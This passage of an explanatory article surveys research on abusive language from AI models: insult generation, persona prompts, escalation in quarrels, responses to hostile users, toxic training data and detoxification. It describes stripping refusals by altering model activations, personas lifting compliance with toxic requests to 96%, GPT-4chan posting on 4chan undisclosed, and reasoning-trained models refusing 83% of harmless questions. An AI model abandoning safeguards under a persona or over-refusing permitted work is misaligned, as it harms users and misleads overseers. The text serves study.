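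More capable models understand better what hurts people, which removes one cause of abuse: accidental insults from a model that misses the implication of its own words. But the same understanding makes a model better able to write a sarcastic insult, such as telling someone whose loaf came out flat, "Thank you so much for sharing this masterpiece." Whether it does so will depend on its training and the context.

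### How machine-written insults differ from human ones

Models can write abuse, but their explicit insults differ somewhat from people's. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) tested whether machine-written abuse could replace human-written abuse as training data for a detoxification system, which turns rude sentences into polite ones. They altered the internal activity of five versions of openly available models to stop them from refusing, so the experiment measured only capability. They then asked the models to rewrite harmless or merely negative sentences as toxic ones.

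The models rewrote two sets of sentences, one of neutral text and one of negative reviews. The table shows how many different insults appeared in each set of rewrites. The human figure comes from an existing dataset of toxic sentences paired with the neutral versions that the models rewrote.

| Writer | Starting from neutral text | Starting from negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| People | 390 | – |
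| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 342 | 353 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 293 | 326 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 320 | 363 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 367 | 386 |
| Cogito v1, 8 billion | 310 | 371 |

All the models used fewer different insults than the people did, although the larger Qwen3 came within four of the human total in one set. Size had no consistent effect on variety. The larger Llama 3 used fewer different insults than the smaller one in both sets, while the larger Qwen3 used more.

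Repetition distinguished some of the models from people more clearly. The larger Qwen3 used one expletive 15,413 times, whereas the most frequent term in the human data appeared 6,080 times. That expletive made up 56% of all uses of Qwen3's five most common toxic terms. The equivalent share was 42% in the human data and 41% for the smaller Llama 3, which by this measure was no more repetitive than people.

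The instruction to add profanity if possible probably encouraged the repetition, since inserting the same expletive into every sentence is an easy way to comply. In one of the paper's examples, a model rewrote a declaration of support for someone by adding an expletive in the middle. The human version was also a compliment with a swear word in it. Neither is an insult, so the study's count of "unique insults" measures the variety of rude words used.

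A detoxification system trained on the human examples scored 0.481 on a combined measure of politeness, faithfulness to the original meaning and fluency. Systems trained on the models' versions of neutral text scored 0.428 to 0.459, and those trained on their versions of negative reviews scored 0.322 to 0.362. Pletenev and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to the models' narrower range of insults.

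The researchers' own figures suggest that variety was not the only cause. Among the systems trained on machine-written versions of neutral text, the best learned from Cogito's output, which contained only 310 different insults. The rewritten reviews contained more variety than the rewritten neutral text for every model, yet they produced worse systems. The researchers note that adding abuse to an already negative sentence often distorted its meaning. They describe their side-by-side comparisons as a human evaluation, but GPT-4.1 did the judging. It preferred the system trained on human examples in 51% to 62% of the cases that it did not call a tie, so the smallest differences were close to nothing.

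The study also leaves out sarcasm and mock politeness, which need no rude words. The sarcasm in Tantucci and Culpeper's experiment suggests that a model with a limited range of swear words can still be good at implied insults.

### Newer models and reasoning models

None of these size comparisons includes a frontier model from 2025 or 2026, and none varies how much a model reasons before it answers, so they cannot show whether larger versions of today's strongest chat models are more or less likely to abuse people.

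Recent toxicity studies mostly address questions other than model size and capability. Surana and colleagues worked with the much older GPT-2. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) found relatively low toxicity in most of the models it covered, with no substantial difference between open-source and proprietary ones. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reported that toxic prompts still tended to draw toxic responses, despite differences in the models' architecture and training. These findings are compatible, because a model can have low average toxicity and still give hostile responses to hostile text.

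Pletenev and colleagues provide a little evidence about reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They classed Qwen3 and Cogito as reasoning models and Llama 3 as an ordinary one. At 8 billion parameters, the two reasoning models used fewer different insults than Llama 3 when starting from neutral text but more when starting from negative reviews, so reasoning did not consistently increase variety. The experiment could not show whether reasoning makes a model more or less willing to be abusive, because the researchers had disabled refusals and asked for the abuse.

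Comparing one generation of models with the next is harder than comparing sizes within a family. A new generation usually has different training data and alignment training, so either of these, rather than size or general ability, could explain a drop in toxicity. Developers of the leading models often keep their parameter counts secret, and even a published count can be ambiguous. Google's GLaM, for example, had 1.2 trillion parameters but used only 96.6 billion (8%) for any one token.

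A direct test would compare chat models of several sizes from one generation, with the same training data and alignment training. Researchers would give them all the same civil and hostile conversations, with and without an instruction to be polite, and count both implied and explicit insults. With reasoning models, they would also have to vary the amount of reasoning, since a model could use the extra steps to notice and soften an insulting draft or to find a more cutting remark.

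## Can instructions, role-play or a hostile conversation draw abuse from a chat model?

A chat model will write abuse for a character, and an assigned persona or a hostile transcript can lead it to produce abuse even when nobody has asked for an insult. There is much less evidence that a current assistant will insult a user for being rude to it. In most experiments the model spoke as somebody else or continued a quarrel between other people, so the results do not carry over directly to a chatbot answering a rude customer.

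### Personas in the system prompt

The best-known persona experiment dates from March 2023. For *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) used the system prompt to assign 90 personas to gpt-3.5-turbo, the model that OpenAI then offered to programmers as ChatGPT. Most personas were historical figures, including dictators, journalists and athletes, but nine were descriptions such as "a good person" or "a bad person". They asked each persona for remarks about more than 120 subjects, including countries, religions and professions, and scored the answers with Perspective.

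Without a persona, the average score was 0.11. It rose to 0.62 for "a bad person" and fell to 0.06 for "a good person". Dictators averaged 0.40, journalists 0.29 and businesspeople 0.15. These figures exaggerate the effect of the persona alone, because the researchers asked for something negative and kept only the highest of five scores for each persona and subject.

The same paper contains a test without either problem. The model also continued 2,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, once each under every persona, with no request for a negative remark. Hostile openings alone were not enough to make this model hostile. About half of the openings were toxic, yet without a persona the continuations had an average toxicity of only 0.09. A few words about character were enough, raising the average to 0.42 for "a bad person" and 0.53 for "a nasty person".

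Part of the effect came from fewer refusals. When the researchers asked outright for toxic remarks, the model complied 13% of the time without a persona and 96% of the time as "a bad person". Complying did not always produce toxic text, since businessperson personas complied 52% of the time and still had low toxicity scores. The remarks were about groups and institutions, not the user. Someone using an app with such a persona might read contempt for their country or religion, but the experiment did not test whether the persona would insult them for asking a civil question.

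Later work found persona effects in other models. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the worst pairings of a persona with a social group raised toxicity more than 40-fold above the model's default. Toxicity can still be low after such an increase if the default is close to zero, as when a score rises from 0.002 to 0.08.

An operator can also use the system prompt to forbid abuse. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a ban still works after developers train a chat model to reason step by step. The study gave open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters about 1,200 toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts, once with a neutral system prompt and once with one that prohibited toxic text. The table shows the expected toxicity of the output, based on Perspective's scores.

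| Reasoning training | Neutral system prompt | Toxicity forbidden | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original chat models) | 17.7% | 13.5% | 24% |
| Imitating a stronger reasoning model | 20.3% | 13.8% | 32% |
| Reinforcement learning, with rewards for good reasoning | 31.4% | 20.9% | 33% |
| Fine-tuning on written-out reasoning | 41.9% | 40.9% | 2% |

The ban had almost no effect on the models in the last row. Those models also refused 83% of harmless questions about right and wrong, compared with 0.5% for the original models, so they had probably become worse at following instructions in general.

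The reinforcement-learning models were more toxic than the originals with either system prompt, and Kini and colleagues conclude that the system prompt had become less able to suppress toxicity. But the ban still cut the reinforcement-learning models' toxicity score by a third, compared with a quarter for the originals. None of the models was close to the frontier in 2026. Every opening message was toxic, so the figures don't describe replies to ordinary messages.

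### Why chat models play villains badly

*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that chat models play villains worse than heroes, even though a persona can easily make a model toxic. The researchers chose 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels, and gave 18 versions of leading chat models a profile of each character and a scene to act out. Another language model looked for lapses from character and rated the severity of each from 1 to 5.

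Each character starts with 5 points. It loses half a point for each point of severity in its lapses, plus a tenth of the severity rating of its worst lapse, and gains 0.15 for every turn it speaks. A villain who speaks ten times and has one lapse of severity 4 would score 5 − 2 − 0.4 + 1.5 = 4.1. On average, moral paragons scored 3.21, flawed but good characters 3.14, egoists 2.71 and villains 2.62. The largest drop was between flawed but good characters and egoists.

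A low score here means unfaithful acting, which can include being too abusive. In one scene, a cunning fairy queen tries to talk her way into the tower of a suspicious king. Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning switched on, wrote a scene in which she openly insulted him and he shoved and threatened her. It lost 16 points for severity. GLM-4.6, the best of the 18 models at playing villains, wrote a tense exchange of smiles and veiled provocations and lost 8. Yi and colleagues describe replacing manipulation with plain aggression as a common failure.

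Their results for individual traits support that description. Among villains, the traits with the highest average penalties were "hypocritical" (3.55) and "deceitful" (3.54). "Cruel" had a penalty of 3.33, lower than the 3.43 for "loyal" among the moral paragons. The five villains that models played best include Francis Begbie, the violent bully in *Trainspotting*, and two characters described as sarcastic in their profiles. These models seem to have much more trouble lying convincingly in character than being unpleasant.

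Yi and colleagues attribute the difficulty to safety training, and point out that Claude Opus 4.1 came 16th despite ranking near the top for general conversation. This is suggestive at best, because Qwen3-Max came last and Grok 4 scored 2.54, almost the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 2.56. The researchers also did not measure how much safety training each model had received, or compare any model with a version that lacked it. Deceit may just be harder to write, since the character has to say one thing while the reader sees another. Reasoning made no practical difference: villains averaged 2.59 without it and 2.57 with it.

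### Five arguments over parking

Researchers in the persona experiments assigned the model a character, whereas Tantucci and Culpeper let the conversation shape how it responded. *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* starts from a principle in their earlier work, that people feel pressure to match the politeness or rudeness they receive, so a polite request calls for a polite answer and an insult for a counter-insult. Tantucci and Culpeper wanted to know whether ChatGPT would follow the same pattern.

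Their transcripts came from YouTube videos of five arguments over parking spaces. Each time they asked ChatGPT 4.0 for the most plausible response and the reason for its choice, they gave it the latest remark and everything the people had said before it. They could then compare each reply with what the person had actually said.

In one dispute, a driver asked another man how he would like his glasses splattered all over his face. The man in the video swore at him, while ChatGPT's version of the man replied sarcastically, "real tough guy, aren't you?" ChatGPT's lines became cruder later in the dispute, when one speaker called the other a "speccy little gobshite" and the other threatened to key his car.

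To compare whole conversations, the linguists gave every turn a score:

(rude formulae × 2) + rude words + personal address + scaled length

A rude formula is a conventional pattern such as "you idiot" or "shut up". Criticism directed at "you" adds one point for personal address. "You fucking idiot" gets 2 for the formula, 2 for its two rude words and 1 for "you", for a total of 5 before the length term. The length term is the turn's word count minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, so turns shorter than average lose points and longer ones gain them.

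The next table applies the formula to four turns. The first and last are from the disputes. The length terms for the middle two are estimates from the paper's other examples.

| Turn | Formulae × 2 | Rude words | "You" | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| "Idiot" | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1.3 | 1.7 |
| "You fucking idiot" | 2 | 2 | 1 | about −0.9 | about 4.1 |
| A 20-word turn containing a threat | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.9 | 4.9 |

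The linguists included length to represent the effort a speaker puts into being rude, and they say the formula does not measure how rude a turn sounds. It still gives odd results. In one of the disputes, a 24-word turn gains 2.6 points for length alone, so a civil turn of that length would outscore "Idiot".

The people were ruder than ChatGPT by this measure. In the statistical model, their turns averaged about 1.57 points and ChatGPT's about 1.04. The difference of 0.53 has a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value, given the data and the model) of 0.08 to 0.97. The manuscript's text gives the interval as 0.04 to 0.73, but the appendix shows that those numbers belong to a different quantity. Swearing accounts for much of the gap, since the people used about 0.38 rude words per turn and ChatGPT about 0.12.

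ChatGPT was more sarcastic, however. Implied insults appeared in 27% of its turns and 9% of the human ones, and the formula gives no points for them. The "tough guy" line scores a little over 1, nearly all of it for the word "you". If every implied insult counted for 3 points, as much as "idiot" before the length term, ChatGPT's average would rise by 0.81 and the human average by 0.27, which would close the gap of 0.53. Nobody knows whether 3 is the right value, but the finding that people were ruder depends on how implied insults are scored.

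The 27% also depends on the judgment of the two linguists, who coded ChatGPT's turns themselves. They coded "I'm just pointing it out—it's called being considerate" as sarcastic, but another reader might take it as an ordinary reproach. In a check on a fifth of the data, the coders' agreement on categories such as sarcasm was substantial but not perfect (kappa = 0.74). The three-to-one difference would probably remain even if some turns were coded differently.

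Tantucci and Culpeper also report that implied insults led to less rude responses, and suggest that ChatGPT used sarcasm to calm the argument. The same blind spot affects this result, because a sarcastic reply to a sarcastic remark would score low for rudeness and appear calm.

### Did ChatGPT match the rudeness and escalate?

The claim that ChatGPT matched the people's rudeness from turn to turn is weaker than the finding about sarcasm. The linguists compared how well ChatGPT's turns and the people's turns balanced the ones before them, and estimated a difference of 0.10, with an interval of −0.44 to 0.65. They conclude from this wide interval around zero that ChatGPT normally matched the turns it followed, as people do.

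An interval that includes zero shows only that the study did not detect a difference. This one also includes 0.53, a gap that the same paper treats as real when it compares overall rudeness. To show that two things are equal, a researcher has to choose in advance the largest difference that would count as negligible, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. Even an average difference of exactly zero would not prove that ChatGPT matched each turn, because it could overreact to half the turns and underreact to the rest.

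The most alarming claim is that ChatGPT became ruder as the arguments went on, with its score rising by 0.08 points per turn. The manuscript's text gives an interval of 0.1 to 0.14, which excludes the estimate, but the appendix gives 0.01 to 0.14, so the 0.1 is presumably a misprint. A one-point rise would take about 12 turns at the estimated rate, and 100 or 7 turns at the ends of the appendix's interval.

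A rise seems likely, though its size is uncertain. Its cause is harder to establish because every prompt contained the argument so far, and the people in the videos were getting angrier. Turn 15 therefore followed both more text and nastier text than turn 3 did. ChatGPT could have been equally ready to be rude throughout and simply predicted ruder lines for angrier people. Testing calm transcripts of the same length, or arguments that stayed equally heated throughout, would help separate the two explanations.

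The linguists had also asked ChatGPT to predict what people would say. A man who has just been threatened to his face is quite likely to swear, and the man in the video did, so an insult is a good prediction of what he says next. By that standard, ChatGPT's sarcasm was often a mistake. It also wrongly predicted the words of a woman who joined one of the disputes. She said "Excuse me" and politely asked the other man to move, but ChatGPT had her tell him to get a grip.

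Tantucci and Culpeper argue that the conversation can override the model's moral safeguards. They quote OpenAI's published rules for its models, which call for warmth and for care about how a reply affects the user. But a predicted insult from one driver to another doesn't break those rules, because it isn't aimed at the user. Some safeguards also remained, since according to a footnote, ChatGPT sometimes asked for confirmation that the work was academic and would not cause harm in real life.

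ChatGPT's explanations of its lines do not settle the matter. After the "tough guy" line, it wrote that mockery shifts the tone from confrontation to ridicule and invites bystanders to disapprove. The linguists treat such comments as the moral reasoning behind the replies. But ChatGPT wrote the comment afterwards, in answer to a new question, and a language model can write a sensible analysis of a line regardless of what produced it.

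The linguists' case does not depend on every one of these numbers. Developers train chat models both to be civil and to adapt to each conversation, and these aims conflict in a quarrel. The linguists doubt that anyone can fully resolve this conflict, because a model trained on human behaviour will reproduce hostility as well as cooperation. Lancaster University's *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better* quotes Tantucci: "When humans escalate, AI, we found, can escalate too." The announcement lists robotics, diplomacy and the mediation of human conflict as areas of concern.

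The experiment is most relevant to products that do a similar job, such as an app that reads a quarrel over text and suggests the user's next message. If the app behaved like ChatGPT in this study, it could suggest a cutting remark that an angry user might not have thought of. The model would then have been induced to produce abuse aimed at a real person, even though nobody asked it for an insult.

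Lancaster University goes further, saying that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge". The experiment did not change the model's parameters, so ChatGPT learned only in the sense that each reply depended on the text before it. Its threat to scratch a car was predicted text and does not show that it wanted revenge. The study also covers only five arguments of one kind and one version of ChatGPT, and OpenAI had already released that version's successor, version 5, when the linguists wrote the paper.

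### Agents that read toxic posts

On the social network Chirper.ai, every account is a language model. Human users write a short description of an account's personality, and the account then posts and comments on its own. For *Harm in AI-Driven Societies* (2026), Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara studied the English part of 10.4 million posts and comments by about 75,000 of these agents. They scored the text with Detoxify, which also penalises friendly swearing, and counted the highest-scoring tenth as toxic.

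Most toxic comments were replies to toxic posts, but a substantial number appeared under non-toxic ones. The researchers defined two rates for each agent. The influence-driven rate is the share of toxic posts that the agent answered with a toxic comment. The spontaneous rate is the share of the agent's toxic comments written under non-toxic posts.

Suppose an agent comments on 20 toxic posts and 180 civil ones, and that 10 of its comments on the toxic posts and 5 of its comments on the civil posts are toxic. Its influence-driven rate is the share of its comments on toxic posts that are toxic, which is 10 out of 20, or 50%. Its spontaneous rate is the share of its 15 toxic comments that were on civil posts, which is 5 out of 15, or 33%. The share of its comments on civil posts that are toxic is much lower, at 5 out of 180, or about 3%.

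The two rates had a strong negative correlation across the agents (−0.814). Coppolillo and colleagues infer that some agents mainly react to toxicity while others produce it independently. However, some of this correlation comes from how the rates are defined. If the agent in the example had answered 15 of the toxic posts with toxic comments instead of 10, and had behaved the same under civil posts, its influence-driven rate would rise to 75% and its spontaneous rate would fall to 5 out of 20, or 25%.

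The researchers also found that the more posts an agent had commented on, the more likely it was to have written something toxic, with the probability reaching 1 at around 150 posts. As with repeated continuations of one prompt, this curve has to rise because each comment is another chance to be toxic. At a constant 2% risk per comment, 95% of agents would have written a toxic one after 150. The number of toxic posts an agent had answered predicted with 87% accuracy whether it had ever been toxic. This is also unsurprising, because agents that comment more answer more toxic posts and have more chances to be toxic themselves, and guessing "yes" for every agent would already have been right 61% of the time.

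The comparison between toxic and civil posts is more informative. The curve rose significantly faster for toxic posts. But the study could count only posts that an agent had chosen to answer, and an agent prone to dark jokes may choose posts that invite them. This makes the effect of exposure hard to separate from that of personality.

Coppolillo and colleagues used a Gemini model to check the descriptions that people had written for the agents. It classified about 68% of the agents that produced toxic comments as having no explicit instruction to be toxic. Gemini's instructions gave hate speech, suicidal thoughts, conspiracy theories and sexual content as examples, but not insults or mockery, so it might not have counted a rude persona created by describing an agent as a grumpy critic. The agents are also mostly older models. Nous-Capybara, an open model, wrote 48% of the content and GPT-3.5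 Turbo 35%, while GPT-4 wrote only 0.3%.

Conversations between models can also stay calm on a provocative subject. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) describes 3,110 debates of 16 turns each about derogatory words in Bangla. Escalation averaged 1.04 on a scale up to 5, and only 0.48% of the debates ended without a resolution. In about 21 debates (0.68%), the models introduced a total of 57 slurs that had not been in the prompt.

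The model playing the aggressor was the first to calm things down in 87% of the debates, and the model playing the victim was first in 13%. The paper attributes this to a reflex from alignment training that makes the accused party concede. The aggressor may simply have backed down first because it had used a slur and had something to apologise for.

### When the user is hostile

A direct test of whether a model retaliates requires a user who insults it while it answers as itself. Such insults are easy to confuse with other bad behaviour by users. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) distinguishes insults and threats against an assistant from attempts to force it to break its rules and from requests for harmful text.

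*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) says a model fails if it responds to a hostile user with mockery, insults, contempt or sarcasm. It also fails if it abuses itself, apologizes endlessly or gives up. The desired reply corrects the work, addresses the criticism or calmly sets a limit. By this definition, a user who writes "your recipe ruined my loaf, you useless machine" should get help with the loaf.

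The available examples suggest that current assistants usually don't retaliate when users are hostile. In November 2026 a journalist told Claude and ChatGPT that she hated them, and described their replies in TechRadar's *Swearing at ChatGPT or Claude?* Claude replied that it would not retaliate and asked what it had got wrong. ChatGPT replied that she did not owe it kindness or respect. When she then tried swearing, Claude wrote, "The swearing doesn't change anything, and I'm not going to flinch or lecture."

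That test was informal and used a handful of messages, and the article quotes three replies. A model that snapped back at one in five hostile messages would still get through three of them without snapping about half the time. The journalist's messages also fell well short of the sustained cruelty that Anthropic had just banned, so her test is weak evidence of how a model would respond after an hour of abuse.

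Tantucci and Culpeper cite an earlier experiment that supports this. Quan and Chen (2025) sent ChatGPT 4.0 artificially rude prompts and found its answers less engaged than its answers to polite ones, but not clearly rude. The same generation of ChatGPT wrote the threat about the car. The tone may have differed because ChatGPT was answering a rude user in one case and supplying lines for angry strangers in the other.

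Less engaged answers are a problem even when they aren't abusive. TechRadar reports an analysis by the company Searchable of more than 8 million messages to AI tools. The chatbot's next reply solved the problem 35% of the time when users complained without swearing or insults, and 24% of the time when they swore or insulted it. The article suggests that rudeness may make useful help less likely. But people probably swear more when a problem is difficult or the chatbot has already failed several times, and the next reply is least likely to solve those problems.

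*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* examined 721,000 pairs of adjacent messages and found that users were more likely to be hostile straight after an assistant had apologised. The apology itself may have annoyed them, or they may have been reacting to the mistake that prompted it.

*How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (2026) examines what an assistant should do when a user has a legitimate task but keeps abusing the assistant. The assistant can set a boundary and carry on, pause, or end the conversation. A polite reply can still leave the user without help. If the user needs an oven temperature, "I can still help when you are ready" does not provide it, whereas a curt answer with the right temperature does. A test that checked only for insults would pass both replies.

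## Where in the training data does the abusive voice come from?

Models learn abusive language from ordinary web pages and books as well as from notorious forums. Toxic pages usually make up a few percent of the collections researchers have audited, which is more than enough for a model to learn how hostile people write. Developers can filter out some of this text, but filtering has drawbacks, and one experiment suggests that leaving some in can make the finished model easier to make less toxic.

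### Toxic pages in web collections

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 8 million pages that Reddit users had linked to, leaving out links from a list of offensive forums. Gehman and colleagues scored the pages with Perspective and classified 4.3% of them, or roughly 340,000, as toxic, compared with 2.1% in an open imitation of the collection. The researchers could trace a page's origin only if it also appeared in the open version, but they still found at least 40,000 pages that people had shared on The_Donald, a forum Reddit restricted access to, and 4,000 from WhiteRights, which Reddit banned.

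Newer collections mostly start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. C4 and FineWeb are cleaned-up versions of it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) sampled a million pages from each of the three and used GPT-4o to separate pages that promote something harmful from pages that merely discuss it.

| Collection | Toxic pages of all kinds | Pages promoting hate or violence | Pages discussing hate or violence |
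|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 0.3% | 3.5% |

Most of the toxic pages involve sex, crime or self-harm, which have little to do with insulting people. The cleaning that produced C4 cut the share of sexual pages from 2.2% to 0.5%, but not the share of hateful ones. It also removed many harmless pages, such as shopping sites, which may be why the hateful pages' share did not fall.

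Even the 0.3% figure is uncertain. On pages labelled by two human experts, GPT-4o found only 61% of those promoting hate or violence, and 27% of the pages it flagged as such were flagged wrongly. The category covers things like racial hatred and harassment campaigns, so a forum where regulars sarcastically call beginners "genius" would probably count as safe. The share of text that could teach a model to sneer is therefore unknown, and probably much larger than 0.3%.

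Other audits give very different figures. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) cites a 2021 study by Luccioni and Viviano that found hate speech on 2–6% of Common Crawl pages. A news report that quotes a hateful speech could count towards that figure but not towards the 0.2%. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) found that 24% of its version of C4 scored above 0.5 on Perspective, whereas Gehman and colleagues had found 2.1% in the open imitation of GPT-2's data. The pages were different, and the two groups may have used different versions of Perspective or scored long pages differently. Such percentages are useful for comparing collections within one audit, but not across audits.

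Books are another source of abuse. Longpre and colleagues removed one type of text at a time from the Pile, a public collection with 22 sources, and trained a new model on the rest. Removing books, about 7% of the data, reduced toxic output by 6%, while removing pages linked from Reddit reduced it by 5%. Removing Wikipedia increased it by 4%. They trained only one model per mixture, so differences this small could partly be due to chance. However, books also had the most profane and toxic text of any source they examined. In a test by Gehman and colleagues, GPT-1, which OpenAI trained on books, produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 60% of non-toxic prompts, compared with 48% for GPT-2. Novels contain many quarrels and villains, so a model could learn to write insults from them without training on forum posts.

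### Why a small share is enough

A small share of a very large collection is still a lot of text. If 0.3% of the pages in a trillion-token collection are hateful, and those pages are of average length, they contain 3 billion tokens, or about 20,000 novels' worth of text.

The rarity of hostile text also matters less once the context contains a clue. Suppose 0.3% of forum threads are hostile, and a jab such as "genius" appears early in half of the hostile threads but in only one in 1,000 of the others. Without any context, the odds that a thread is hostile are about 1 to 332. One jab makes the odds 500 times higher, or about 3 to 2, which is a probability of 60%. A second jab would raise the probability above 99% if the two were independent, although in real threads they rarely are. Learning these associations helps a model predict hostile threads, so training reinforces them. The style is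 also easier to learn because it uses stock insults and predictable comebacks.

Gehman and colleagues showed how far a modest amount of text can shift a model's tone. They trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 documents, less than 2% of the number in its original training data. The table shows how often at least one of 25 outputs was toxic.

| Extra training | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
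|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| Non-toxic documents | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| Toxic documents | 93% | 77% | 96% |

The extra civil documents came last and were all of one kind, so they probably had more effect than if OpenAI had scattered them through the original training. Even after this extra training, GPT-2 still wrote something toxic after most toxic prompts, so the training had not removed its ability to produce toxic text.

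### GPT-4chan

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open base model from the research group EleutherAI. All of his fine-tuning data, millions of posts, came from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan known for hateful and extremist content. The resulting model, GPT-4chan, reproduced the board's style, including its racism, insults and threats.

Kilcher then had a bot use the model to post on /pol/ itself, without telling the other users that it was a machine. Most users did not realise this. Some agreed with it or praised its humour, while others argued with it or tried to bait it. He also published the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, which restricted and then disabled access to it. More than 300 people signed a petition condemning the deployment.

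GPT-J was trained on the Pile, whose compilers had left out some sources because they were too toxic or explicit. Kilcher then fine-tuned it on the kind of material they had excluded, and the resulting model, GPT-4chan, wrote that way by default. But GPT-4chan is weak evidence about how a civil assistant might turn abusive. Kilcher had in effect requested the abuse through his training data, and the model had no alignment training to overcome. It was also replying to threads on /pol/, where the original GPT-J might have written hostile posts too.

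### Filtering text before training

Developers usually clean web text in stages. *The FineWeb Datasets*, a 2024 paper, lists the steps used for the FineWeb collection. Its developers blocked certain web addresses, extracted the readable text from the remaining pages and selected the language they wanted. They then used rules to filter out repetitive or low-quality text, removed near-duplicates and altered personal details such as email addresses. Only the address blocking targeted toxic content, and the developers acknowledge that a significant number of toxic documents remain.

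Some developers also use a word list to filter pages. The original C4 left out every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities, whatever the page was about. A more selective method is to score each page for toxicity and remove pages above a cutoff. A lower cutoff removes more abuse but also more harmless text.

Longpre and colleagues measured the trade-off in a 2023 study for which they trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They used Perspective to filter C4 at several cutoffs and compared models trained on the filtered text with one trained on the unfiltered text. To test recognition, they fine-tuned each model to identify toxic text.

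| Pages removed from C4 | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxic text | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | no change | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −24% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −35% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −52% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Any listed word | 79% | −26% | −1.8% | – |
| Score below 0.06 (the least toxic) | 92% | +16% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

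The word list reduced toxicity about as much as the 0.7 cutoff but deleted 50% more text. Even the strictest filter only lowered the toxicity score for toxic openings from 84.6 to 55.0 out of 100. Longpre and colleagues note that the models may have answered questions worse partly because they had less text to learn from. Having less text cannot be the whole explanation, because removing the least toxic 8% improved the answers.

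Developers often filter for quality by keeping only pages that resemble Wikipedia or books. In the same study, this unexpectedly increased toxic output by 7% to 11%, perhaps partly because the books contain a lot of strong language. But removing the highest-quality pages also increased toxic output, by about 10%, so a page's quality score is a poor guide to its effect on tone.

Newer filters are meant to distinguish harmful text from discussion of harm. Mendu and colleagues trained a small model called HarmFormer on 253,000 pages that GPT-4o had labelled. Its F1 score was 0.91 for sexual content but only 0.51 for hate and violence. Many of its false alarms were reports of hateful incidents, which resemble hateful text. The researchers have not yet trained a language model on the filtered pages, so the effect on a model's behaviour is still unknown.

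Filters can also change whose writing a model learns from. Gehman and colleagues warned that filtering with Perspective could reduce the amount of text by African-American authors, because the classifier has a dialect bias.

### Rewriting abusive text

Developers could also rewrite toxic passages while keeping the information in them. *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. The system instructs a language model to write a polite version of a sentence such as "Try reading the recipe next time, genius." At each step, it compares the model's predictions with those of a smaller model fine-tuned on hate speech. It lowers the scores of the words to which the smaller model gives the highest probability relative to the first model, and lowers them further when the two models' predictions differ more.

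The system writes several versions and chooses the one with the highest combined score:

λ × (1 − toxicity) + (1 − λ) × similarity to the original

Shao and colleagues set λ to 0.5, which gives low toxicity and high similarity equal weight. Suppose "The recipe explains that step" has a toxicity of 0.05 and a similarity of 0.80, while a version that keeps the sarcasm has a toxicity of 0.30 and a similarity of 0.95. The plain version scores higher, at 0.875 to 0.825.

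They rewrote a dataset of hate speech in this way and fine-tuned four base models on the result. For GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation out of 25 fell from 54% to 18%. (The paper's summary gives the starting figure as 42%, which was the score of the best competing methods.) For LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, the share fell from 59% to 16%. Rewriting with the instruction alone reduced GPT2-XL's figure only to 48%, so most of the reduction came from suppressing the toxic model's favoured words.

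These results do not show that rewriting a whole pretraining corpus would work as well, because the four models were trained on the polite rewrites only after learning from unaltered web text. Some of the benefit may come from extra training on civil text of any kind, which also helped in Gehman and colleagues' experiment. The Detoxify classifier both helped choose the rewrites and scored the finished models, so the test may favour text that suits it.

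The fine-tuned models also became more repetitive. For GPT2-XL, a measure of how many different three-word sequences it used fell from 0.46 to 0.22. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting can weaken sarcasm and emotional intensity. A model trained on a corpus without sarcasm might be less sarcastic, but it might also be worse at recognising sarcasm.

### The case for keeping some toxic text

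Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that toxic training data can make toxicity easier to remove later. Their argument concerns features, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as toxicity. A model represents more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so some of the directions overlap. The researchers measure a feature's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature:

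entanglement of feature *i* = the largest |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| for any other feature *j*

Each *v* is a direction with length 1, so the result runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same line). If toxicity overlaps with informal speech by 0.8, removing one unit of toxicity also removes 0.8 units of informality. In a very small test model, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. They reasoned that a model trained on more toxic text might represent toxicity more separately, so developers could remove it with less damage.

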